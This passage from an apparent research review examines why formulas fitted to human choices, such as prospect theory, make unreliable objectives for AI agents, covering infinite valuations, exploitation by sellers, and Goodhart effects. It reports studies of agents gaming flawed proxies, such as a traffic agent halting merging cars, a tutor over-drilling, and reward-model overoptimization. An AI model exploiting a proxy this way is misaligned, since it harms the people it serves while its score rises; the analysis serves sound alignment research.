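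These results are compatible with those of Pedroni and colleagues, because Andrews and colleagues tested whether one group's valuations of gambles predict another group's, while Pedroni and colleagues tested whether a person's fitted parameter stays the same when the kind of question changes. An agent acting for an individual in unfamiliar circumstances needs that stability.

### Larger datasets and more flexible models

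One response to all this is to collect far more choices and fit a model that can represent almost any pattern. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a way to estimate how much this could help, called completeness:

completeness = (error of a simple rule − error of the model) / (error of a simple rule − lowest possible error)

The simple rule might be that people value a gamble at its average payoff. The model's completeness is 0.75 if that rule has an error of 100, the model has an error of 70 and the lowest possible error is 60. The lowest possible error is above zero because people give different answers to the same question.

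For gambles with two or three outcomes, several studies that Liang reviews found existing economic models to be nearly complete, meaning that they predict choices almost as well as any model with the same inputs could. More data could still reveal patterns that these studies missed. But if a model is already close to that limit, researchers can make much better predictions only by measuring something else, such as how the experimenter described the gamble. Collecting more choices between stated sums at stated probabilities would not supply that information.

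In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected a much larger dataset of choices between more than 13,000 pairs of gambles. Neural networks trained on it predicted people's choices better than prospect theory did. However, in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas and colleagues (2024) found a bias in the data. When one gamble was plainly worse than the other, the online participants' choices were closer to an even split than those of participants in a laboratory study. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants were choosing more randomly. They added noise to a network trained on the laboratory data, and it predicted the online choices better than any other model not trained on them.

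If they are right, a network trained on the larger dataset learns, in part, how carelessly people answer online. This helps predict online answers, but in an agent's objective it would make the agent rate a plainly worse option almost as highly as a better one.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) introduces Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Given a description of an experiment in ordinary words, Centaur predicts what a participant will do next. It predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment, and it also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or some of its structure.

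Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues report that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people manage about seven. So a model can match people closely across 160 experiments and still behave nothing like them in another. Centaur's success with altered tasks is evidence of transfer, but mostly to tasks that psychologists would recognise as variations on existing ones.

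### Features with a weight of zero

A new feature is harder to deal with than a larger amount of a familiar one. When a prize grows from $100 to $1 million, the formula may greatly overstate or understate how much better the larger prize is, but it still ranks more money above less. If an option has a feature that the experiment lacked, the formula has no term for it, so the agent ignores that feature even if people would consider it terrible.

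Suppose an agent has to raise $10,000 for a client. It can sell some of her shares at the market price, or a painting by her late mother, for which a collector offers $100 more than its market price. She could buy the shares back next week, but the collector will never sell the painting. Applied to the gain over market price, Tversky and Kahneman's value function, with its exponent of 0.88, gives the sale of the shares a value of 0 and the sale of the painting a value of 100^0.88, or 57.5, so the agent sells the painting.

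A formula that took the permanent loss into account might be

value = v(x) − d × I

where x is the gain in money, I is 1 if the client can never undo the choice and 0 otherwise, and d is how much she minds. If d is above 57.5, the agent should sell the shares. But I was 0 in every gamble that Tversky and Kahneman's participants saw, so their choices fit any value of d equally well.

A mistake in the exponent would be easier to detect. If the right exponent were 0.68 instead of 0.88, the extra $100 would have a value of 23 instead of 57.5. The agent would still prefer $100 to nothing, and further choices about money would reveal the mistake. Choices about money alone could not reveal the right value of d, or even that the formula should include d.

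Blanco and colleagues' experiment probably contains a real example of this. The partner in their dictator game was passive, so the guilt coefficient measured how people treat somebody who has done nothing to them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second player responded to a partner who had just cooperated. Those responses correlated with contributions to the shared pot and with offers in the ultimatum game, but the guilt coefficient did not correlate with either. Blanco and colleagues suggest that much of the behaviour was driven by reciprocity (the wish to return good or bad treatment) and the expectation of it. An agent with only the guilt coefficient would treat a generous partner and a hostile one alike if the payoffs were the same.

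A parameter can also be zero because something in the experiment seemed not to matter there. Eckstein and colleagues set the learning rate after failures to 0 in the butterfly game because that version of the formula fitted best. If an agent used this formula in the box game, each coin would raise its estimate for the good box towards 1, and no number of failures would lower that estimate after the boxes swapped. With the average decision noise from the butterfly game and a starting estimate of 0.5 for the other box, the agent would try that box only about once in 200 turns. The human players, many of them children, dealt with two to nine swaps in 120 turns.

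A model that reads descriptions, as Centaur does, may still take an unfamiliar feature into account. Its underlying language model was trained on a great deal of text about families and heirlooms, so it might well predict that the client would keep her mother's painting. But that prediction would come from the text, not from the choices in the experiments, so Centaur's accuracy in those experiments would be little reason to trust it.

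Designers can also add the missing term and run a new experiment in which the feature varies. For example, they could ask clients how much extra money would persuade them to give up something irreplaceable. This works only for features that somebody has thought of, and an agent that can invent its own options may find some that involve other features.

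## Which extreme options does a fitted formula overvalue?

An agent can make serious errors even when every option is a sum of money with a stated probability. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, cumulative prospect theory assigns infinite value to some gambles whose average payoff is small. This results from the combination of the value function's exponent α and the weighting function's parameter γ.

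### A ticket worth one dollar

Consider a ticket that pays x dollars with probability 1/x and otherwise nothing. Its average payoff is always $1, whether it offers a 1% chance of $100 or a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million. The value function turns the prize into x^α. For a small probability p, the weighting function is close to p^γ, so

value ≈ x^α × (1/x)^γ = x^(α − γ)

When α is 0.88 and γ is 0.61, the exponent is 0.27, so the value grows without limit as the prize increases. If the ticket pays c dollars on average instead of one, its value is multiplied by c^γ and still grows without limit.

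For a prize of $1 million, x^α is about 190,500. The one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of 0.000219, which is 219 times its probability, so the ticket has a value of 41.7. To find the highest price P that the agent would pay, treat the price as a loss, since the agent almost always loses it:

2.25 × P^0.88 = 41.7

The solution is about $28. An agent choosing between the ticket and a sure gain, with nothing to pay, would value the ticket at $69.

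| Prize | Chance of winning | Sure gain of equal value | Highest price the agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 100 | $3.72 | $1.56 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $17 | $6.68 |
| $1 million | 1 in a million | $69 | $28 |
| $1 billion | 1 in a billion | $577 | $230 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in a trillion | $4,800 | $1,900 |

These figures use the complete weighting functions for gains and losses. The approximation p^γ is 9% too high at a probability of 1% but only 0.04% too high at one in a million. In the last three rows, loss aversion makes every price about 2.5 times lower than the matching sure gain, but it doesn't slow the growth in price, which still rises by a factor of 8.3 with each thousandfold increase in the prize.

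The first row is at the edge of the fitted range, and the formula overvalues that option modestly. The other rows lie outside the range, and how much the formula overvalues them depends entirely on the shape of the weighting function near zero. For a one-in-a-trillion chance, the weight is about 48,000 times the probability.

### The return of the St. Petersburg paradox

A similar problem arises in the St. Petersburg game, which economists thought they had solved in the eighteenth century. A player flips a coin until it lands heads and gets $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the average payoff, so the average is infinite, but people will pay only a small amount to play. Daniel Bernoulli explained this in 1738 by arguing that extra money matters less to a person who already has more. Under a power function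 with an exponent of 0.88 and no probability weighting, the game is worth only about $16.

Blavatskyy, in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?*, shows that probability weighting undoes this solution. Under cumulative prospect theory, the possibility that the game ends on flip n adds roughly

(2^γ − 1) × 2^((α − γ)n)

to its value. With the median parameters, each term is 21% larger than the one before, so the total is infinite. It is finite only if α is less than γ. Even if the game stops after 40 flips, which reduces its average payoff to $40, the agent values it as highly as a sure gain of about $18,000.

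One could object that nobody can offer a game with an infinite average payoff. This objection works for expected-utility theory, because the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a gamble with a finite average always has a finite utility if each extra dollar adds no more utility than the last. Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, prove that it fails for prospect theory. Suppose a gamble always pays at least $1, and pays more than x dollars with probability x^(−1.4). Economists often use distributions of this shape to describe large fortunes. The gamble averages $3.50 and pays more than $1 million about once in 250 million draws. The contribution of large payoffs to its value is proportional to

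x^(α − 1) × x^(−1.4γ) = x^(−0.974)

A sum of such terms grows without limit when the exponent is −1 or higher, so the agent assigns infinite value to a gamble worth $3.50.

If α is below γ, the formula gives a finite value to any gamble over gains that has a finite average. A gamble that averages c dollars can pay more than x dollars with a probability of at most c/x, since otherwise those payoffs alone would bring the average above c. When α is below γ, the value stays finite even if that probability is as high as c/x for every large x.

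### What the repairs cost

The simplest fix is to use parameters with α below γ, but most experiments don't support it. Blavatskyy lists estimates from eight studies, and only those by Camerer and Ho and by Wu and Gonzalez meet the condition. The sure gain equivalent to the $1 million ticket is $90 with Abdellaoui's estimates, $69 with Tversky and Kahneman's, and $6 with Bleichrodt and Pinto's. It is less than a cent with Wu and Gonzalez's and less than a tenth of a cent with Camerer and Ho's. Blavatskyy doubts that prospect theory would still describe people's choices better than its rivals if researchers had to keep α below γ when fitting it.

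A designer could instead put a ceiling on the value function, which Rieger and Wang show would keep the value of every gamble finite. Choosing the ceiling is difficult because the value function of Tversky and Kahneman's participants showed only slight signs of flattening up to $400. For gambles with a finite average, the logarithm that Bouchouicha and Vieider fitted to their participants' choices would also work without a ceiling, since it grows more slowly than any power.

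Rieger and Wang also propose a new weighting function. In its simplest form, it has one parameter, b, between 0 and 1:

w(p) = (4 − 4b)p³ − (6 − 6b)p² + (3 − 2b)p

For very small probabilities, the polynomial is close to (3 − 2b)p, so no small probability can get more than three times its proper weight. The $1 million ticket is therefore worth less than 53 cents. But the polynomial also gives a 1% chance a weight below 3%, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's fitted function gives it 5.5%. Rieger and Wang chose the polynomial for its mathematical properties and did not fit it to anyone's choices.

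They also consider keeping the formula but allowing only gambles whose prizes are limited or whose extreme prizes are sufficiently rare. They find this unsatisfying when the task is to find the best possible gamble, because the search may return one with infinite value. A limit on prizes also has to be fairly low to help. With a limit of $1 trillion, the agent would still pay $1,900 for a ticket worth $1.

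### A seller with no limit on profit

Others can exploit an agent that overvalues such tickets. *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences* (Azevedo and Gottlieb, 2012) proves that a firm offering gambles to such consumers can make its average profit as large as it likes. The theorem's conditions hold for almost every version of prospect theory in the literature.

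The median parameters use the same exponent for gains and losses, so multiplying the prize and the price by the same number never changes the agent's decision. An agent that pays $1.56 for a 1% chance of $100 will also pay $1.56 million for a 1% chance of $100 million. The seller makes $560,000 on average and can multiply the amounts again. Tversky and Kahneman's participants did see 1% chances, so only the stakes are outside the fitted range.

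Curvature in the value function isn't needed either, as Liu, Miller and Psomas, in *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*, show with a simpler model. Their buyer values money in a straight line and uses a single weighting function for all outcomes. The seller picks a probability p that the buyer overweights and offers a bet that wins a dollars with that probability and otherwise loses

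a × w(p) / (1 − w(p))

The buyer is exactly indifferent to this bet at every a, while the seller's average profit is

a × (w(p) − p) / (1 − w(p))

Since w(p) is greater than p, the profit is positive and proportional to a. The seller can combine the bet with an ordinary sale by giving the goods away to anyone who accepts the bet.

Azevedo and Gottlieb also prove that for any gamble, there is another that both the firm and the consumer prefer. Because the two can always agree on a better deal, standard models of monopoly and competition have no equilibrium with such consumers.

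A real agent can't lose more than it has, but it may lose most of that. Li, Liu and Shui (2024) note in *Portfolio Choice under Loss Aversion* that when funds are limited, the firm can take all of the consumer's wealth with a probability approaching one. For example, an agent managing $100,000 would exchange all of it for a one-in-3.3-billion chance of $1 trillion, which has an expected value of about $300. Ebert and Strack's gambler loses everything over a long series of bets, while this agent can do so in a single bet. The seller must still convince the agent that it could pay the prize.

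Banning lotteries would not necessarily protect such buyers. *On the impossibility of protecting risk-takers* (Hinnosaar, 2016) describes an auction in which the seller uses no random device and only the winner pays. The highest bidder gets the object and pays nothing if the second-highest bid is below a certain fraction of the winning bid. Otherwise, the winner pays a very large fixed sum. Each bidder therefore faces a high chance of getting the object free and a small chance of owing the large sum. If buyers give too little weight to very large losses, the seller can increase the average payment without limit by raising the fixed sum. If buyers have limited budgets, the seller's profit depends mainly on those budgets, not on what the object is worth to the buyers.

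Hinnosaar's result requires that a loss of L dollars with probability 1/L matters less and less as L grows. Hinnosaar writes that virtually all prospect-theory models meet this condition. However, Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters do not. With an exponent of 0.88 and a γ of 0.69 for losses, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million has a value of −31, and a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $1 billion has a value of −115. An agent with these parameters is vulnerable to the lottery tickets but not to the auction, at least by this argument.

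Each of Rieger and Wang's changes to the formula limits the value of rare gains, but if the designer also applies it to losses, the agent gives too little weight to rare disasters. With their polynomial at b = 0.5, an exponent of 0.88 and a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25, the agent would accept $1 in return for a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $3 billion, which is an average loss of $3. Multiplying both amounts by the same number doesn't change its decision. Hinnosaar points out that the changes don't prevent this kind of exploitation.

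### Portfolios with no best position

Ordinary investments can lead the agent wrong just as a dishonest seller can. *Behavioral Portfolio Selection in Continuous Time* (Jin and Zhou, 2008) calls a maximization problem ill-posed if the investor can raise its objective without limit, so that no best portfolio exists. Jin and Zhou regard this as a sign that the problem is set up wrongly. If the formula assigns infinite value to any asset the market sells at a finite price, such as the gamble that averages $3.50, the investor can borrow enough to buy it.

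A much simpler market can also be ill-posed. In an example from Carassus and Rásonyi (2011), in *On Optimal Investment for a Behavioural Investor in Multiperiod Incomplete Market Models*, an investor wins a dollar for each dollar staked with probability p, and loses it otherwise. With the median parameters, a stake of n dollars has a value of

n^0.88 × [w₊(p) − 2.25 × w₋(1 − p)]

where w₊ and w₋ are the weighting functions for gains and losses. The bracket doesn't depend on the stake. If it is negative, the best stake is zero, and if it is positive, a larger stake is always better. The change comes when p is about 0.788. At 75%, the agent stakes nothing. At 80%, a stake of $1,000 has a value of 13 and a stake of $1 million has a value of about 5,600, so the agent borrows as much as it can, with a one-in-five chance of losing it all. An agent with logarithmic utility would stake 60% of its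 wealth on the same bet. Prospect theory isn't the only objective with this defect, since an agent that simply maximizes its average payoff would stake everything whenever p is above 50%.

Whether there is a largest worthwhile stake depends on how losses compare with gains at very large amounts. He and Zhou introduced a measure of this, the large-loss aversion degree, in *Portfolio choice under cumulative prospect theory* (2011). It is the limit, as y grows, of

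(badness of losing y) / (value of gaining y)

With equal exponents, this ratio is always λ, or 2.25, so an agent that accepts a bet at one stake accepts it at every stake. If the exponent for losses is higher than the one for gains, the ratio grows without limit as the stake rises, which eventually stops the agent from raising it further. If the exponent for losses is lower, the ratio falls toward zero, and the agent will accept even a terrible bet if the stake is large enough. The stake required can be too large to occur in practice. With exponents of 0.89 for gains and 0.88 for losses, the agent accepts a 1% chance of doubling its stake and a 99% chance of losing it only when the stake exceeds 10^158 dollars.

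A higher exponent for losses than for gains makes the best stake finite but not necessarily sensible. Abdellaoui's estimated exponents are 0.89 for gains and 0.92 for losses. With Tversky and Kahneman's other parameters, they imply a best stake of $1.70 when the chance of winning is 80%, and about $300 million when it is 90%. The second stake is finite only because the exponent for losses is 0.03 higher.

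Removing probability weighting doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues calculated how much loss aversion an investor without it needs for a best portfolio to exist. For a fair bet that wins a small amount with a high probability p and loses a large one otherwise, an investor with an exponent of 0.88 needs a λ of at least

(p / (1 − p))^0.12

A bet that wins $1 with a probability of 99.9% and loses $999 otherwise earns nothing on average. An investor needs a λ of at least 2.29 to turn it down, so one with a λ of 2.25 wants an unlimited position in it. The λ needed to turn down such a bet rises without limit as the bet becomes more lopsided.

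Financial firms often restrict such positions with a Value at Risk limit, which caps the loss that a portfolio has a small probability, such as 1%, of exceeding. The 99.9% bet would pass because its loss is too rare to count toward the limit. In *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection*, Baggiani, Herdegen and Khan (2025) study investors who do not weight probabilities. They prove that if the exponent for losses is no higher than the one for gains, a Value at Risk limit fails to keep the problem well-posed in some markets that offer no risk-free profit. An Expected Shortfall limit, which caps the average loss in the worst cases, can fail in the same way.

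More chances to trade create further failures. In another of Carassus and Rásonyi's examples, an investor watches a random price movement and then chooses how much to stake on a fair coin flip. Suppose the investor bases the stake on the movement so that it exceeds y dollars with probability y^(−1.4), the same distribution as before. The stake averages $3.50, and each possible win is matched by an equally likely loss of the same size. But γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which gives rare large gains more weight than equally rare losses. The formula therefore assigns infinite value to the gains and finite value to the losses, however large λ is. Capping the stake makes the bet's overall value finite, but that value still grows without limit as the cap rises.

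An investor who trades continuously has even more ways to shape the payoff. *Optimal Portfolio Choice for a Behavioural Investor in Continuous-Time Markets* (2012) shows that a well-posed problem then requires

α < β and α/γ ≤ 1 ≤ β/δ

where β and δ are the exponent and the weighting parameter for losses. Tversky and Kahneman's values violate the first condition, because α and β are equal, and also the second, because α/γ is 1.44. The requirement that β be at least as large as δ also conflicts with Rieger and Wang's repair, which needs β to be smaller than δ so that no gamble with a finite average is infinitely bad. No pair of loss parameters satisfies both. The paper suggests that the cause is the variety of payoffs available in continuous trading, together with the lack of any limit on debt. Jin and Zhou likewise note that one of their ill-posed cases, in which the investor borrows heavily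 and concentrates the losses in ever rarer events, depends on there being no floor under the investor's wealth.

### Do people pay these prices?

People don't seem to behave this way. They offer little to play the St. Petersburg game, and Hinnosaar knows of no seller that runs auctions like the one described above. Liu and colleagues conclude that prospect theory without further restrictions does not accurately predict the simple selling methods used in practice. They prove that the buyer's distorted view of probability brings the seller no extra revenue when the seller charges fixed prices and can randomize only over certain bundles of goods. People also have limited wealth and credit, may doubt that anyone would pay out $1 trillion, and may ignore a chance of one in a trillion.

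All of this defends people's choices, but it counts against using the formula as an objective. If people refuse the $28 ticket because they ignore tiny chances, the weighting function has the wrong shape near zero. If they refuse because they distrust the seller or can't afford to lose the money, the formula lacks a term for trust or ruin. Carassus and Rásonyi apply the formula literally and infer that Tversky and Kahneman's participants would find a bet with an 80% chance of winning infinitely satisfying. The participants' answers concerned sums of up to $400 and give little reason to believe that, but an agent guided only by the formula has no reason to refuse such a bet.

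People sometimes behave this way too. Many buy lottery tickets that cost more than they pay back on average. Hinnosaar also points to the millions of Americans without health insurance, who save the premiums and accept a small chance of bankruptcy, although some may be unable to afford insurance. People may therefore overweight small chances, as the fitted formula implies, but its estimate of how much could still be wrong by a factor of thousands. Experiments on such extreme gambles are hardly possible, since nobody could pay the prizes or collect the losses. An agent that searches through millions of options is far more likely than a person to come across a ticket like the ones in the table.

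## What does stronger optimization do to errors the experiments never revealed?

The harder an agent searches, the more likely it is to find options that its formula overvalues, including kinds that were not in any experiment. Researchers call this problem Goodhart's law, after the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. They call the measure the "proxy" and what it stands in for the "true reward."

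### A rare error and a long search

Suppose an agent picks investments for a client. Nearly all the options are worth between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and the formula scores them exactly right. But one option in 1,000 lies outside the fitted range. The formula scores these options above all the others, although each one would cost the client $500. If the agent compares n options drawn at random, the chance that it meets at least one of the bad ones is

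1 − 0.999^n

| Options compared | Chance of meeting a bad one | Average result for the client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | $49 |
| 2 | 0.2% | $66 |
| 13 | 1.3% | $85 |
| 100 | 9.5% | $42 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −$279 |
| 1 million | Almost 100% | −$500 |

More search helps at first, because the best of 13 ordinary options is usually better than the best of two. Beyond about 13 options, the average result falls, and beyond about 180, the client loses money on average. The agent's score doesn't show this decline, because it keeps rising as the search gets longer.

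An experimenter would probably miss the problem too. The formula ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, and a test on 100 random options has a 90% chance of containing no bad ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar case where the reward is a weighted average of an answer's true acceptability and an irrelevant feature. In the paper's example, training a model on this reward lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward looked predictive in the training data.

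### Random errors and broken formulas

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of proxy failures into four kinds. In regressional failure, the score is the true value plus random noise, so the top-scoring option tends to be one whose noise happened to raise its score. In extremal failure, search reaches options so unusual that the proxy no longer tracks the true value, as in the investment example. In causal failure, the agent raises the proxy without affecting what it used to indicate. A client who keeps buying a product probably likes it, but an agent that hides the alternatives can increase her purchases without making her like it more. In adversarial failure, someone else exploits the proxy, such as a seller of overvalued lottery tickets.

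Random noise is usually the mildest of these problems. If true values and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution, then, measuring from the average,

expected true value = score × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

If true values have a standard deviation of $10 and noise has a standard deviation of $5, an option's true advantage over the average is expected to be 0.8 times its scored advantage. The best scorer among 1,000 options scores about $36 above average and is worth about $29 above average. Among a million options, the best scorer scores about $54 above average and is worth about $44 above average. The score exaggerates the benefit, but more search still finds better options. Gao and colleagues note that noise of this kind can never make the true reward fall as the score rises.

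Noise is more dangerous when its distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how such noise changes the result of selection. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent accepts only options that score at least 20. If the noise has the same distribution, the accepted options have an average true value of about 10. If the noise instead exceeds any amount x above 1 with probability 1/x², that average is only about 0.1. Almost all the high scores then come from noise, because noise above 20 occurs once in 400 options, while a true value of even 10 practically never occurs.

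Raising the standard makes this worse. Options that score at least 10 have an average true value of about 0.2, but those that score at least 20 average only about 0.1. Kwa and colleagues prove that with sufficiently heavy-tailed independent noise, raising the standard eventually returns the average true value of the accepted options to that of an option picked at random. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although it means that selection stops helping, not necessarily that it does harm. With sufficiently light-tailed independent noise, the average true value instead rises without limit, as long as true values have no upper limit.

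Errors in a fitted formula are not random noise, so these theorems don't apply to them directly. But a formula that assigns unlimited value to some gambles, as prospect theory does, can have errors of any size. Whether those errors behave like heavy-tailed noise depends on how often such gambles appear among the agent's options.

### When must a proxy mislead?

An objective that omits something people value can mislead an agent even without noise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent that divides limited resources among several things people care about, when its objective includes only some of them. The agent can always improve its score by taking resources from those the objective omits. If it settles on a final state, all the omitted things end up at their lowest possible level.

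Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total benefit is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement together, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to about 14, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

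The loss would be larger if diversity and well-being could fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any incomplete proxy can push the total benefit below any given level if the omitted things can fall far enough. The theorem requires that people's total benefit could not stay above a fixed level while any one thing they value rose or fell without limit, so it doesn't cover cases where gains in one thing can always make up for losses in another. It also assumes complete optimization, whereas a weaker agent might stop near the peak.

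A fitted formula could omit any feature that never varied in the experiment, such as whether a choice is reversible. Money creates a related problem because people want it mostly for what it buys. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to the final one. Suppose reaching the final goal gives a reward of 100 but is possible only once every 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 per step. If the proxy reward also gives 5 for each step at the intermediate goal, the agent scores far more by staying there forever. A utility function fitted to choices between sums of money could similarly lead an agent to accumulate money and never spend it.

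A proxy can also fail when it includes every relevant feature but weighs them wrongly. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this with geometry. It represents each way of behaving as a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat sides, and the proxy and the true reward each increase fastest in a particular direction. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction increases both rewards at first. When the agent reaches a side of the solid, it has to turn and move along that side, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

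For example, imagine an automated tutor that can explain ideas for up to three hours a week and drill test questions for up to five. The proxy gives one point for every hour of either activity. The true reward, which measures the benefit to the pupil, gives two points for each hour of explanation and subtracts one for each hour of drilling. The tutor begins by increasing both activities equally. After three hours of each, the proxy is 6 and the true reward is 3. Explanation has reached its limit, so the tutor adds two more hours of drilling, which raises the proxy to 8 and lowers the true reward to 1.

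Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in simulated grids, trees and random environments, using proxies that mixed the true reward with a random one. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased. The fall was more likely when the proxy was further from the true reward. The percentage depends on how the researchers generated the environments and rewards, so it does not estimate how often real systems fail.

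A more pessimistic theorem concerns the amount of information a designer needs. In Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the agent knows its environment perfectly and chooses whatever outcome scores highest. For the result to be safe, the proxy must contain at least

D / p

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is larger when pursuing an arbitrary objective would be much worse than the designer's minimum standard. With a standard of 0.5 and a result of about 0.001 for an arbitrary objective, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. Tversky and Kahneman's 25 participants made fewer than 20,000 choices in the main set of gambles, and each choice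 provides at most one bit.

That comparison depends on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. A formula such as prospect theory is useful because a few answers about money can predict many others. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes that share the same value, but argue that the requirement could still be enormous because the agent may be unable to reach most groups. For money alone, where people nearly always prefer more to less, the theorem probably exaggerates the difficulty. It is more relevant to an agent whose choices also affect many things that the experiment did not measure.

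### Agents of different ability

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents do worse on the true reward when they have a flawed objective. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, playing an Atari game and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some tests they also varied training time, the precision of the agents' actions or the quality of their information.

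The larger agents did worse on the true reward with five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases the change was sudden. One traffic agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the agent's proxy was the average speed of all vehicles. Smaller networks learned to let the cars merge smoothly, while larger ones stopped the cars before they could join, which kept the rest of the traffic moving quickly but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of this behavior.

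Four of the nine proxies included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly, like a formula with an inaccurate loss-aversion coefficient. Larger networks lowered the true reward with only one of these, although longer training lowered it with another. Four other proxies replaced or omitted a consideration, and larger networks did worse with three of them. The ninth proxy measured speed on only part of the road and also failed. Nine examples can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that a missing term may be more dangerous than a slightly wrong weight.

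In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even in the behaviour of the fully trained agents, so a good correlation didn't show that the proxy was safe to optimize. What counts as failure can also depend on the person. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they defined the true reward as the patient's expected cost. A patient with good insurance might have preferred the safer treatment.

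### Searching against a learned reward

Much of the evidence on stronger search comes from language models. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a developer optimizes a reward model harder and harder. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then generated n answers to each question, picked the one that a smaller model scored highest, and checked how the large model scored it.

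They measured the strength of the search by how far it moved the distribution of answers from the original one:

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The true score followed the curve

true score = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. It rises until d reaches a/(2b) and then falls, while the smaller model's own score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That is a longer search than it sounds in terms of n and a shorter one in terms of d, which rises only from 2.4 to 3.2.

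Training a language model on the reward, instead of using the reward to pick from its answers, produced a similar rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions. The highest true score they reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

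In Aouad and colleagues' theoretical model, the upper limit on the gain grows very slowly with the amount of data. Multiplying the data by 500, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the limit by only about 37%, even if every comparison is relevant to the question. They conclude that developers should let optimization grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Their model assumes that the values of different answers are independent and normally distributed, so it doesn't cover an agent that finds a new kind of option with an extreme score.

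*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares how well a judge predicts preferences with how well it trains another model. The judges were language models that chose the better of two short stories, some after reasoning and others immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger reference judge trained on Reddit votes. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the immediate judges produced the better writer in seven of eight comparisons, according to the same reference judge.

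An earlier version of one judge also trained a better writer than a later version did, even though the earlier version agreed with the reference less often (79.2% of the time versus 82.3%). In another test, the score of a writer trained by a reasoning judge rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 scored at that point by a writer trained by a judge with no special training.

It is less certain whether the stories were really better or worse. The reference judge also answered immediately, so it may have favoured judges like itself. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, not only in whether they reasoned. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story by the writer trained by the immediate judge in 42 pairs, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of that writer's stories began with the same line.

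Both 2026 studies used models much less capable than the strongest current systems, and earlier results differ on what to expect from stronger models. Pan and colleagues found that larger agents often exploited a flawed objective more. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the true score peaked at almost the same value of d for both.

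### Has anyone optimized a human-fitted formula?

The objectives in these experiments are either hand-written rules or reward models with millions or billions of parameters, not formulas with a few numbers fitted to people's choices. The traffic simulation contains a standard formula for how people drive, but it controls the other cars and is not the agent's objective. There is no known experiment in which researchers gave an agent a fitted utility or discount function, made it search harder and harder, and then asked the people concerned how they valued the results.

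A large reward model and a short formula probably fail differently. The reward model can have odd errors almost anywhere, and a long search may find them by chance. The formula has smoother errors, and designers can often work out where they will be largest, such as at very high stakes or very small probabilities. But an agent can also reach these errors more easily, because it only has to keep moving in the same direction.

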